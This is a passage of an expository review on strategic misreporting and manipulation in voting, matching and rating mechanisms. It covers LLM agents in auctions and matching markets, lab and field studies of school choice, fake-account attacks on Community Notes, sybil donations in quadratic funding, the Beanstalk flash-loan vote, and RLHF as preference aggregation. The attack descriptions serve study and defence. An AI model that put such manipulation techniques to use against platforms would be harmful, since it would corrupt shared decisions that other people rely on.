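In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) built a test with 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. In half of them, a voter can gain by lying, and a program checks every possible ballot to find the best one. When such a lie exists, a randomly chosen ballot is one 22% of the time. They give no results for language models and found no peer-reviewed study that reports them for this task. But a model that can run code could also check every ballot, at most 120 per election, so it should have little difficulty finding useful lies in small elections where the ballots are known.

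In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested manipulation directly in matching markets, where participants rank the places they want. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash everyone's preferences in markets with five participants on each side. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places immediately in order of first choices, the models often misreported their preferences and often got a better place by doing so. Under a more complicated mechanism that is also open to manipulation, their misreports often backfired. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the rules or overthought them.

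Models also misreport their preferences when there is nothing to gain. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in second-price auctions, where honesty is a dominant strategy. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. In a strategyproof school-matching mechanism, the models ranked 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. A short explanation that a rejection only moves an applicant on to the next choice cut this to 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues chose weak models because stronger ones were already close to honest and left little to improve.

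## Laboratory experiments with people

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely check whether a ballot reflects what the voter really wants. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign the preferences themselves. For example, they can tell a participant that a project is worth $8 to him and pay him $8 if it goes ahead. If he reports a value of $12, they know the report is false. This method assumes that participants care only about the money, but some clearly care about other things too.

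### Few people find the dominant strategy unaided

The pivotal mechanism charges people only when their report changes a yes-or-no decision, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) gave participants positive or negative values for a project and asked them to report a value. According to Healy, in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, only 10% of the reports were honest, and 13 of the 20 participants never reported their true value. In *Secure Implementation: Theory and Experiment*, Saijo and Yamato (2007) quote Attiyeh and colleagues' conclusion: "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

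Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that participants couldn't see why honesty was best. In the earlier example, Dana pays $4 whether she honestly reports $6 or claims any other value above $4. Whatever the others report, some lie does as well as the truth, so Dana can see the advantage of honesty only by considering many possible reports from them. Mori and Kawagoe varied how much help participants got in seeing this advantage. About 17% of reports were honest when participants had only the rules, compared with 47% when they had a detailed table of payoffs.

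Other participants reasoned strategically but misread the rules in a consistent way. Soyama and Mori (2009), in *Truth-Telling Performance of the Pivotal Mechanism under Adaptive Learning*, describe their earlier experiment, in which 64% of reports were honest. Many of the dishonest reports would have been the best choice for someone who had forgotten the charge for changing the decision.

### Wrong reports can still give the right outcome

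*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared two mechanisms at a Japanese and an American university, with 40 participants for each mechanism. Participants played eight or ten rounds, with a new partner each time. The experimenters showed them only tables of payoffs, with their possible reports renamed 1 to 25, to rule out confusion about the rules.

The first mechanism was the pivotal one. One person in each pair valued the project at −6 and the other at +8, so it should have gone ahead. Saijo and Yamato give the results for all 180 pairings:

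| What the pair did | Pairs | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Both played a dominant strategy | 90 | Goes ahead |
| Another Nash equilibrium with the right outcome | 60 | Goes ahead |
| A Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome | 1 | Rejected |
| Not an equilibrium | 29 | Rejected |

In half the pairs, at least one person didn't follow the dominant strategy of answering honestly, yet the decision was right in 150 of 180 cases (83%). Random choices would have approved the project only 44% of the time. Casella and colleagues (2006) found something similar when people had a stock of votes to spread over several decisions. Individual choices differed from the theory's predictions, but the total benefit to the group matched them almost perfectly.

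In the second mechanism, pairs chose the size of a project. One person's ideal was 12 and the other's 17, and the mechanism took the average of their reports. It then added payments that gave each person, before rounding and rescaling,

*payoff = −½ × [(own report − own ideal)² + (other's report − own ideal)²]*

Your own report affects only the first term, so you lose 8 points if you report a number that is 4 away from your ideal, whatever the other person does. Here both people were honest in 146 of the 180 pairs, or 81%.

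Cason and colleagues compared two mechanisms to test the effect of bad equilibria. Under the pivotal mechanism, more than half of the 625 possible combinations of choices were Nash equilibria, and 165 of those wrongly rejected the project. The second mechanism had only one equilibrium, the honest one. But the mechanisms also differed in how much money a lie cost, and only one pair ended up in a bad equilibrium. The simpler explanation is that people stop lying when every lie costs them money.

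Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, identified the rules that a mechanism can carry out with both a dominant strategy for everyone and no bad equilibria. The rule must be strategyproof and pass a second test. If everyone submits a false report and nobody's payoff would change if they alone switched to the truth, the false reports must lead to the same outcome as the true ones. Few voting rules pass both tests. With single-peaked preferences and no payments, any rule that passes both is dictatorial or inefficient. For a yes-or-no project, no rule that passes both always chooses the option with the highest total value.

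### School places

A school authority usually gives each pupil a priority at each school, for example because the pupil lives nearby. Two procedures use the same priorities and ranked lists of schools in different ways.

Under the Boston mechanism, each school first considers only the pupils who ranked it first and gives them permanent places in order of priority. Pupils still without a place are then considered for any places left at their second-choice schools, and so on down their lists.

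Under deferred acceptance, pupils apply to their first choices. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choices, and a school can drop a pupil it was keeping to make room for an applicant with higher priority. Places become final when there are no more rejections.

Suppose three schools, North, South and West, have one place each. Lea and Max both rank North first, South second and West third, while Noor ranks South first, North second and West third. Lea has the highest priority at North. At South, Max has the highest priority, followed by Noor and then Lea.

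| Procedure | Max's list | Lea gets | Max gets | Noor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Honest | North | West | South |
| Boston | South first | North | South | West |
| Deferred acceptance | Honest | North | South | West |

Under the Boston mechanism, Max ranks North first and is rejected, and South is full by the time he applies there. He does better by pretending to like South best. Under deferred acceptance he has no need to pretend, because he can still displace Noor at South after North rejects him. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the pupils.

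In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) ran 12 sessions, each with 36 University of Michigan students and seven schools with 36 places in total. Participants knew only their own payoffs and submitted one list without practice. In half the sessions, preferences depended partly on school quality and distance, so many participants wanted the same two small schools. In these sessions, a first choice paid $16 and a last choice $2. In the other half, preferences were random. The experiment also included top trading cycles, another strategyproof procedure, in which pupils in effect swap their priorities.

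| Procedure | Honest lists, realistic preferences | Honest lists, random preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 14% | 28% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72% | 56% |
| Top trading cycles | 50% | 43% |

Most of the lying under the Boston mechanism made strategic sense. Two thirds of participants ranked the school in their own district, where they had priority, higher than they truly preferred it. As a result, 71% got the school they had listed first, but only 29% got their true first choice. Real school districts had been publishing figures like the 71% as evidence that the mechanism worked, but such figures can be high even when people have learned to game it.

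With realistic preferences, participants would have earned an average of $12.55 under Boston and $12.08 under deferred acceptance if all of them had been honest. The lists they actually submitted earned them about $11.15 and $11.71, respectively, which put deferred acceptance ahead. Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009), in *A Comment On: School Choice*, repeated the calculation using far more combinations of lists from different sessions. Deferred acceptance still led Boston in this setting, but its reported lead over top trading cycles disappeared.

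In other experiments, the results depended heavily on the setting. *School choice under complete information* (Chen, Liang and Sönmez, 2016) repeated the realistic version with participants who knew everyone's preferences, and top trading cycles then did best on both honesty and efficiency. *School Choice and Information* (Pais and Pintér, 2006) found that people were much more likely to be honest when they knew nothing about the others. *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms* (Featherstone and Niederle) studied a symmetric case with private preferences, where honesty can be an equilibrium under Boston. In the laboratory, Boston could be more efficient than deferred acceptance in this case.

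### Making the best choice obvious

More than a quarter of participants misreported under deferred acceptance even in the treatment with the least misreporting, although they could not gain by it. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, the economist Shengwu Li (2017) offers an explanation of why some dominant strategies are harder to recognise than others. Honesty is obviously dominant if, for each alternative strategy, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of the alternative, counting from the first point where the two call for different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has such a strategy.

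Kawagoe (2022), in *An Overview of Behavioural Mechanism Design*, gives the example of a bidder who values an item at $10. In a sealed second-price auction, the worst result of bidding $10 is losing and gaining nothing. The best result of bidding $11 is winning at a low price, say $8, and gaining $2. Bidding $10 would also have won at $8, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

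In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 faces a simpler choice at each price, to stay or to leave. Leaving earns nothing at any price. At $9, staying with a plan to leave at $10 earns nothing at worst. Above $10, staying can only lead to a loss or to nothing. The bidder can work this out without imagining what the others might do.

Li tested the two auctions with groups of four bidders, who played the dominant strategy more often in the ascending auction. Li also had groups of four divide prizes in order of priority. When people submitted ranked lists and a computer chose for them, about 36% of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had played honestly. When people took turns picking a prize, about 7% did. The two procedures give the same result if everyone plays well, so the difference comes from mistakes.

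Obvious strategyproofness is rare. Kawagoe reports a proof by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski that, in general, no mechanism that always produces stable matchings is obviously strategyproof. A matching is stable if no pupil loses a preferred place to somebody with lower priority there. The result applies to deferred acceptance, which always produces stable matchings.

Li's definition is also stricter than the ordinary meaning of "obvious". In a majority vote between A and B, a supporter of A may vote for A and see B win, or vote for B and see A win. Voting for A is therefore not obviously dominant under the definition, although hardly anyone would find it confusing. The definition is more useful for auctions and queues than for ballots.

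### Learning over repeated rounds

People who don't see the best choice at first may find it by experience. Soyama and Mori had students play 18 rounds against a computer that reported 50, 70 or 90 at random. The students' true value was always 70. Some decided whether a project went ahead, under the pivotal mechanism, and others decided how large it should be. The students did not see the payoffs in advance, but in one version of each they were:

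| Student's report | Yes-or-no project, if the computer reports 50, 70 or 90 | Adjustable project, if the computer reports 50, 70 or 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0, −9, 9 | 0, 200, 0 |
| 70 (true) | 0, 9, 9 | 200, 400, 200 |
| 90 | −2, 9, 9 | 0, 200, 0 |

A lie made no difference in two rounds out of three with the yes-or-no project, but meant a loss of 200 points every time with the adjustable one. Honesty was about the same in the first nine rounds, at 49% for the yes-or-no project and 46% for the adjustable one, but rose to 58% and 86% in the last nine. This fits the evolutionary models, in which lying can survive if it is punished too rarely.

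Learning can also lead a group away from an equilibrium. Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang compared the Groves–Ledyard and Walker mechanisms for paying for a public good, both of which have efficient Nash equilibria. Healy reports that Groves–Ledyard was significantly more efficient, apparently because people's choices under Walker never settled down.

Under Walker, the amount of the good is the sum of everyone's requests. As a simplified example, suppose three people all want the total to rise by 3 units. If each adds 3 to their own request, the total rises by 9 and overshoots by 6. If each then subtracts 6, the total ends up 12 too low. The Groves–Ledyard mechanism penalises requests far from the others' average, which discourages such jumps. Healy cites another experiment, by Chen and Charles Plott, in which choices settled quickly when the penalty was large.

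Healy's experiment compared five mechanisms for public goods. Participants mostly behaved as if the others would repeat their average choice from the last few rounds. A model of this habit was better at predicting which mechanisms would settle than a model that assumed equilibrium from the start. A version of VCG for adjustable projects was the most efficient, although only half the reports made under it were honest. Most of the false reports earned participants as much as the truth would have. The Walker mechanism often left people worse off than if they had not taken part.

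### When people retaliate

Some of the multi-stage mechanisms described earlier use the threat of large fines to make people tell the truth. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested such mechanisms in a setting where buyers and sellers know what a good is worth but a court does not.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 but claims to value it at 40 to get a lower price. If the seller challenges the claim, the buyer pays a fine of 50 and can then buy the good at 70. A buyer who really valued it at 40 would refuse, so accepting exposes the lie and the seller collects the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 50. In theory, a lying buyer accepts because doing so gains 30, so sellers would challenge every lie and buyers therefore don't lie.

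But a buyer who has just lost 50 may be angry enough to give up a gain of 30 to make the seller pay a fine and lose the sale. Fehr and colleagues found that the fines provoked this retaliation even when the challenge was justified. A seller who expects it has good reason to leave a lie unchallenged. The buyers understood the mechanism well enough, but they cared about more than money. Fehr and colleagues achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency with a revised mechanism that took account of people's wish to return good or bad treatment.

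This kind of failure is especially hard to fix with automation, because a program can impose the fine without fail, but the fine itself provokes the retaliation.

### Behaving differently because an algorithm is learning

Many automated processes infer people's preferences from their behaviour rather than asking people to report them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built an online music player and gave participants different descriptions of its recommendation algorithm. People told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour to algorithms in ordinary life. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it later.

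This behavior resembles that of the passengers who take extra buses to influence a city's network. It need not be dishonest, since somebody who clicks "like" more often because the algorithm learns from clicks may be giving it better information. But people with the same taste can respond differently to the same song, depending on what they believe about the algorithm. A designer who treats clicks as plain evidence of preference will misinterpret some of them, and changing the algorithm may change what the clicks mean.

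The experiment was about recommendations for one listener, so nobody was trying to outvote anyone else. People who can shift a shared decision have another reason to adapt their behaviour, though each usually has less influence over the result.

### Lies and mistakes call for different remedies

A mistake can distort an outcome as much as a lie. If Max carelessly lists West first under deferred acceptance, he gets West and Noor gets South. The rule prescribes a different outcome for their true preferences, so the process is unfaithful.

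Better explanations can reduce mistakes. The payoff table in Mori and Kawagoe's experiment did so, and Kawagoe cites a second-price auction experiment in which more people bid honestly after hearing that it was their dominant strategy. Under the Boston mechanism, good advice increases misreporting. Chen and Sönmez quote officials in Minneapolis who told parents to name a true favourite first and make their other two choices "realistic". Families who follow such advice well gain at the expense of those who never hear it, and only a different mechanism can prevent this kind of misreporting.

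Explanations also do not help when people have motives that the experimenter left out. Kawagoe mentions a study that attributes some false bids in second-price auctions to spite. A bidder who expects to lose can still raise the price the winner pays by bidding higher.

The exact percentages are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Klijn and colleagues (2019) list experiments on deferred acceptance with honesty rates from 44% to 75%, and Kawagoe gives a range of 40% to 80%. Chen and Sönmez's participants had 15 minutes to decide, and in the realistic version the payoffs for their best and worst schools differed by at most $14. Real families have weeks, can ask other parents, and have far more to lose. They should therefore make fewer mistakes under deferred acceptance but also lie more skilfully under Boston, so the difference between the two mechanisms could well be larger outside the laboratory.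 But university students are probably better than most people at reading rules and payoff tables, so a mechanism that confuses them is unlikely to work for a whole city.

Assigned preferences make comparisons between mechanisms trustworthy, because the experimenter can give people the same preferences under each. They also remove the difficulty real participants face in working out what they prefer. A student whose payoff sheet lists $16 for one school and $13 for another knows which is better, while a parent choosing between two real schools may not.

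## Observation of automated systems in use

Boston's public schools used the Boston mechanism until 2005. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006), written by economists who helped replace the mechanism, describes how it affected families.

### Boston's wasted second choices

The district's own guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice". A parents' group in the west of the city told members to back up a popular first choice with a "safe" second. When the economists asked school staff to name the most popular elementary school, the staff named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, and the staff said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

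The lists didn't reveal what families truly wanted, so Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever a family wants. If more pupils rank a school first than it has places, it fills up in the first round, and everyone who ranks it second wastes that choice. Many parents clearly knew this. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 pupils ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. The Timilty, a middle school that took pupils from the whole city, had 263 places, and 618 pupils ranked it first, but 536 still ranked it second. The economists point out that parents interested in citywide schools had no neighbourhood group to warn them.

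| Pupils in the 2001–02 data | Number |
|---|---|
| All those studied | 15,135 |
| Ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second | 2,910 |
| Of these, got no school on their list | 782 |
| Of these, would have got one by leaving out the second school | 63 |

The last figure is only 0.4% of pupils, but it covers just one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. It leaves out families who put a safer school first instead of their true favourite and got in, when an honest list would have got them a place at a school they preferred.

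An argument about fairness persuaded the city. The superintendent told the school committee that a strategyproof algorithm "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise well. A community task force had preferred top trading cycles, but officials were uneasy about letting families trade priorities they held because of a sibling. In July 2005 the committee chose deferred acceptance.

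When the economists ran both mechanisms on the old elementary-school lists, 77.9% of pupils got their stated first choice under the Boston mechanism and 73.7% under deferred acceptance. The change therefore looked slightly harmful by the measure that districts like to publish. But parents had written those lists for the old rules, so the comparison shows only what would happen if they kept ranking schools the same way.

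The economists also failed to reproduce between 5.9% and 8.3% of the official assignments, depending on the grade. Staff had placed some pupils by hand, used inconsistent definitions of a sibling and followed unwritten policies. Some families may therefore have lost or gained a place for reasons that did not appear in any published rule.

### Misreporting with nothing to gain

People misreport under deferred acceptance outside the laboratory too. In the United States, a clearinghouse uses a version of deferred acceptance to match graduating medical students to hospital residencies. It is not perfectly strategyproof, but simulations suggest that at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could gain by misreporting. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports a survey of 579 students at 23 medical schools, taken after they had submitted their lists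 but before they knew the results. About 17% said that their list was not their true order of preference, and 5% said that they had chosen it strategically.

The 5% is the better measure of confusion, because most of the others cited reasons such as a partner's location and may have thought that "true preferences" meant the quality of the programme. But surveys can also miss people who misreport, as a study of Israeli psychology graduates showed.

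Since 2014, applicants to master's and doctoral programmes in psychology in Israel have submitted ranked lists to a clearinghouse. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarship is prestigious and unconditional, so almost everyone should prefer the funded place. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered a funded one. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one.

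Every email from the system advised these applicants to be truthful, and the website explained why. In a later survey of 53 applicants who had misreported in this way, only 29 admitted it.

Few applicants lost money by misreporting. Of 130 who misreported, 3 would have won a scholarship if they had ranked it just above the unfunded place, and at most 10 if they had ranked it first. Applicants whom no programme wanted were about twice as likely to misreport as the others, which means many of the mistakes concerned scholarships the applicant had no chance of winning.

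College admissions in Hungary provide a much larger test, with about 100,000 applicants a year. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices cost the applicant money, so roughly 1.4% to 2.1% of all applicants paid for the mistake. The average loss was $6,600, in a country where output per person was $10,300 in 2013.

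Other students benefited from the mistakes. An earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2017), reports that they moved waivers from richer to poorer students. They also increased the number of people who went to college, because many poorer applicants listed only funded places. Nobody had chosen these effects, and both depart from what the rule prescribes for applicants' true preferences, though a reader may welcome them.

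Low expectations seem to be part of the reason people turn down free money. In 2012, the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of waivers in business, law and the social sciences, but left most other fields alone. The draft estimates that the resulting competition raised the share of school-leavers making such mistakes by 19 percentage points, from a base of 6%. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, a later study of the same system, also found that applicants made more of these mistakes when waivers became harder to get.

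Hassidim and colleagues found similar evidence when they reanalysed the ranked lists from Li's laboratory experiment on dividing prizes. Participants received random priority scores from 1 to 10, and those with the lowest score were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than those with the highest. Because the scores were random, differences in ability cannot explain the gap.

If people mainly leave out options they could not have got anyway, the assignments are closer to what the rule would produce from honest lists than the omissions suggest. But the lists become a misleading measure of demand. Boston's officials hoped to learn from honest lists which schools families wanted most, and a school will look less popular than it is if applicants leave it out because they don't expect to get in.

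### How Community Notes scores a note

In a school match, officials know who the applicants are. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is open to volunteers who meet a few conditions, such as having a verified phone number. These volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then selects which notes the public sees. Meta and TikTok run similar systems.

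A majority of helpful ratings is not enough. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that the algorithm places every rater on a line according to their past ratings, which usually amounts to a political spectrum. It then models each rating as

*predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's position × note's slant)*

A note normally needs a score above 0.40 to appear. If each rating of a note is plotted against the rater's position, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is the note's slant. The line's height at the centre of the spectrum, minus the average and the raters' usual generosity, is the note's score.

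Suppose 90 raters at +0.5 give a note 1 (helpful) and 10 raters at −0.5 give it 0. The average rating is 0.9, but the line rises from 0 on one side to 1 on the other, so its height at the centre is only 0.5. If all 100 gave the note 1, the line would be flat and the height would be 1. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings.)

This makes it useless to flood a note with votes from one side, but also makes the system slow and selective. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X had published only 8.3% of submitted notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

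The rule can also fail without any manipulation. In 2026, a false claim spread on X that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that volunteers wrote fifty notes to correct it and none reached consensus. A rule that requires agreement across sides will hide a correction if raters on one side will not accept a verifiable fact.

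### Manufacturing agreement

The algorithm infers a rater's position from past ratings, so a manipulator can fake a position by choosing how to rate old notes. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated this with the system's real data. They added 100 false accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes as a person at a chosen point on the spectrum would. The algorithm placed the accounts between −0.4 and +0.4, a spread that covered most of the range they were aiming for. If accounts like these all rate one note as helpful, the algorithm will treat their ratings as agreement between opponents.

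They then calculated how many recent notes such accounts could lift over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The ranges below depend on how extreme the accounts' positions can be.

| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift above 0.40 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 | 27.2–31.6% |

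Ten accounts would cost about $30 in phone plans for a month, plus 50 cents' worth of time to cast the ratings. This estimate covers only the cost of deceiving the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards.

The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If everyone who likes a note is a little left of centre and someone on the far left rates it unhelpful, the fitted line tilts upwards towards the right and its height at the centre rises. The score therefore violates monotonicity in the ordinary sense, which requires that extra opposition never help a note. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally worked out what ranking methods of this kind guarantee, so researchers must discover such properties by testing.

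Suppressing a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they could see were helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though these raters did not coordinate. A filter is supposed to remove people whose ratings keep disagreeing with the final result. Once there were enough of these raters, their ratings changed the result, so the filter no longer removed them.

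These simulations probably overstate the danger to X today because they leave out many of its defences. But even when all raters were honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished under every realistic condition that Truong and colleagues tried. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it left only 1.3% unpublished.

Strategic rating appears to have occurred at least once outside a simulation. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from 84 posts by Conservative politicians and related accounts. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts, and an unusually high share of the notes disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. The five accounts may not have caused all the removals, since other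 Conservative supporters may have sincerely disliked the same notes.

X has since made coordination harder. Social Media Today reports that when the system detects contributors acting together, it treats their ratings as if they came from one user. After the work with Selvam and colleagues, X also began calculating a second score from ratings it had requested from contributors, and holding a note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. This seems a better defence than requiring more ratings for every note, which would delay corrections that already arrive late.

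### Quadratic funding and the value of a false name

False names are worth more when the outcome is money. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, uses a pool of money to top up people's donations to projects. If *n* people give a project the amounts *c₁* to *cₙ*, the project should receive

*(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

The donors pay their own contributions and the pool pays the rest. Many small donations therefore attract far more from the pool than one large one:

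| Donations | Project receives | Share paid by the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Library: nine people give $1 each | 9² = $81 | $72 |
| Game: one person gives $9 | 3² = $9 | $0 |
| Game: the same person gives $1 under each of nine names | 9² = $81 | $72 |

The formula is well justified if donors are separate people who act independently. Once nine people have given the library $1 each, an extra cent from any of them raises the library's total by about nine cents. Each will keep giving until another dollar for the library is worth only a ninth of a dollar to them. At that point the nine together value the next dollar at one dollar, so it is efficient to stop there.

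In practice the pool is limited. If it holds $72 and everyone is honest, the library gets all of it. If the game's supporter donates under nine names, both projects qualify for $72 and each gets $36. A supporter who also owns the game gets the $9 in donations back and makes a $36 profit, all of which would otherwise have gone to the library.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used versions of this formula since 2019. Its reviewers found groups of accounts that seemed to belong to one person, and collusion in which projects offered donors something in return for a donation. In 2022 it introduced Passport, a tool that scores each account on evidence that a distinct person is behind it.

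Identity checks cannot stop collusion. The game's owner could give $1 each to eight real friends and ask them to donate it. The pool's contribution is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair adding 2√(*cᵢcⱼ*). The library's nine donors form 36 pairs, and each pair brings in $2. In 2019, Buterin suggested reducing the amount for pairs who repeatedly support the same projects. Gitcoin adopted a version of this, but it also penalises people who just have similar tastes.

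The amount of money that went to the wrong projects is hard to establish because any estimate depends on a judgment about which accounts were false. An enthusiastic newcomer who gives $1 each to a list of popular projects looks much like one of nine accounts with the same owner.

### A vote captured with borrowed money

Beanstalk was a blockchain project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited assets in its common pool received votes in proportion to their deposits. A two-thirds majority could pass an emergency proposal one day after somebody submitted it, and the project's code would then carry it out automatically.

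In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the pool's assets to the attacker. A day later, the attacker took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled. A single transaction then did the following:

1. It borrowed about $1 billion.
2. It deposited the money with Beanstalk, which gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes.
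3. It passed the proposal, and the code handed over the pool.
4. It repaid the loan.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept $75 million to $80 million of it. The other members could have read the proposal during the day before the vote, but nobody could intervene between the vote and the payment.

The rule about who could vote failed because it gave control to someone who owned the deposit for only a few seconds. The code counted the votes correctly, and the attacker didn't misreport any preferences or use false names. Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would have prevented the flash loan attack. It would not stop an attacker who buys a majority in advance, as long as the pool is worth more than the votes cost.

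### Identity, repetition, stakes and the power to intervene

| System | Check on identity | Repetition | What is at stake | Could a person stop a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, college and residency matching | Officials know each applicant | Usually once per applicant | A place or a scholarship | Yes, though in Boston this also meant unwritten exceptions |
| Community Notes | Phone number | Constant | Which corrections the public sees | Yes, X can suspend accounts and change the algorithm |
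| Gitcoin | Evidence of a distinct person | Regular rounds | Shares of a matching pool | Yes, before it pays the projects |
| Beanstalk in 2022 | None | One vote was enough | The whole pool | Not between the vote and the payment |

These systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a single feature. Still, verified identity did little to prevent misreporting in the matching systems, since nearly a fifth of the relevant Israeli lists were false even though each came from a known applicant. High stakes do not prevent mistakes either, and in the open systems they mainly give attackers more reason to try.

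Repeated participation can both help and harm an automated system. Medical students take part in the residency match once, so each year's applicants have to learn the same lesson, and decades of experience have not eliminated the error. Community Notes raters take part repeatedly, which lets X look for accounts that keep acting together but also lets an attacker build a convincing false history.

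The size of the worst loss depended most on whether someone could intervene. X can withdraw a bad note and Gitcoin can withhold a payment, but Beanstalk's code completed the theft before anyone could respond. Where a vote can empty a treasury, delaying its execution would add protection with little downside, provided that somebody is watching and has the authority to act.

### Working without true preferences

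None of these systems records what people really want. The same behaviour can come from preference, habit, fatigue or strategy, which the textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the inversion problem. If a Boston family got the school it ranked first, that school may have been its favourite, or the family may have ranked it first as a compromise, wisely or needlessly. For the same reason, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues could not calculate how much the old mechanism harmed families overall.

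To detect misreported preferences, researchers look for choices that make no sense under any plausible preference, such as turning down a scholarship. This gives a minimum estimate, because it misses every misreport about options without an obvious order. For example, if an Israeli applicant ranks their second-favourite university first to improve their odds, the list looks normal. Sudden policy changes, such as Hungary's cut in waivers, help identify causes, but only for the kinds of mistake that researchers can already detect.

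Manipulation is even harder to identify in ratings, because a rater who marks down every note critical of one party may be a manipulator or a sincere partisan. *Needs More Ratings* cites evidence that contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with. The five accounts in the British election stood out partly because they sometimes posted exactly the same text. A group that varied its wording and rated other notes in between would be much harder to find, so the known cases probably under-represent skilful manipulation.

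## AI models trained on many people's preferences

People who compare a chatbot's answers, like raters on Community Notes, supply data to an algorithm that produces one result for everybody. Developers usually use these comparisons to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines people's judgments much as a voting rule does.

### From comparisons to one model

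Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure:

1. People known as labelers see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every response a score, so that differences in score predict the labelers' choices.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to give responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

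The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

*chance of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))*

Equal scores for X and Y predict an even split, and a lead of 1 for X predicts that 73% of choices will favour X. The data are anonymous, so a 60% share for X could mean that every labeler is unsure and leans slightly towards X, or that 60% firmly prefer X and 40% firmly prefer Y. The fitted scores are the same in both cases.

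Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the model's scores rank responses by their Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. At the best possible fit, each response's predicted win rate against the others equals its actual win rate, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. Responses with higher scores always have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank responses by how often they win, as the Borda count does.

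Suppose A, B and C are possible chatbot responses, the nine voters compare every pair, and the chatbot initially gives each response equally often. The last two columns show how often it gives each one after weak and strong training towards high scores.

| Response | Win rate | Fitted score | After weak training | After strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | −0.15 | 29% | 0.2% |
| B | 50% | 0 | 33% | 5% |
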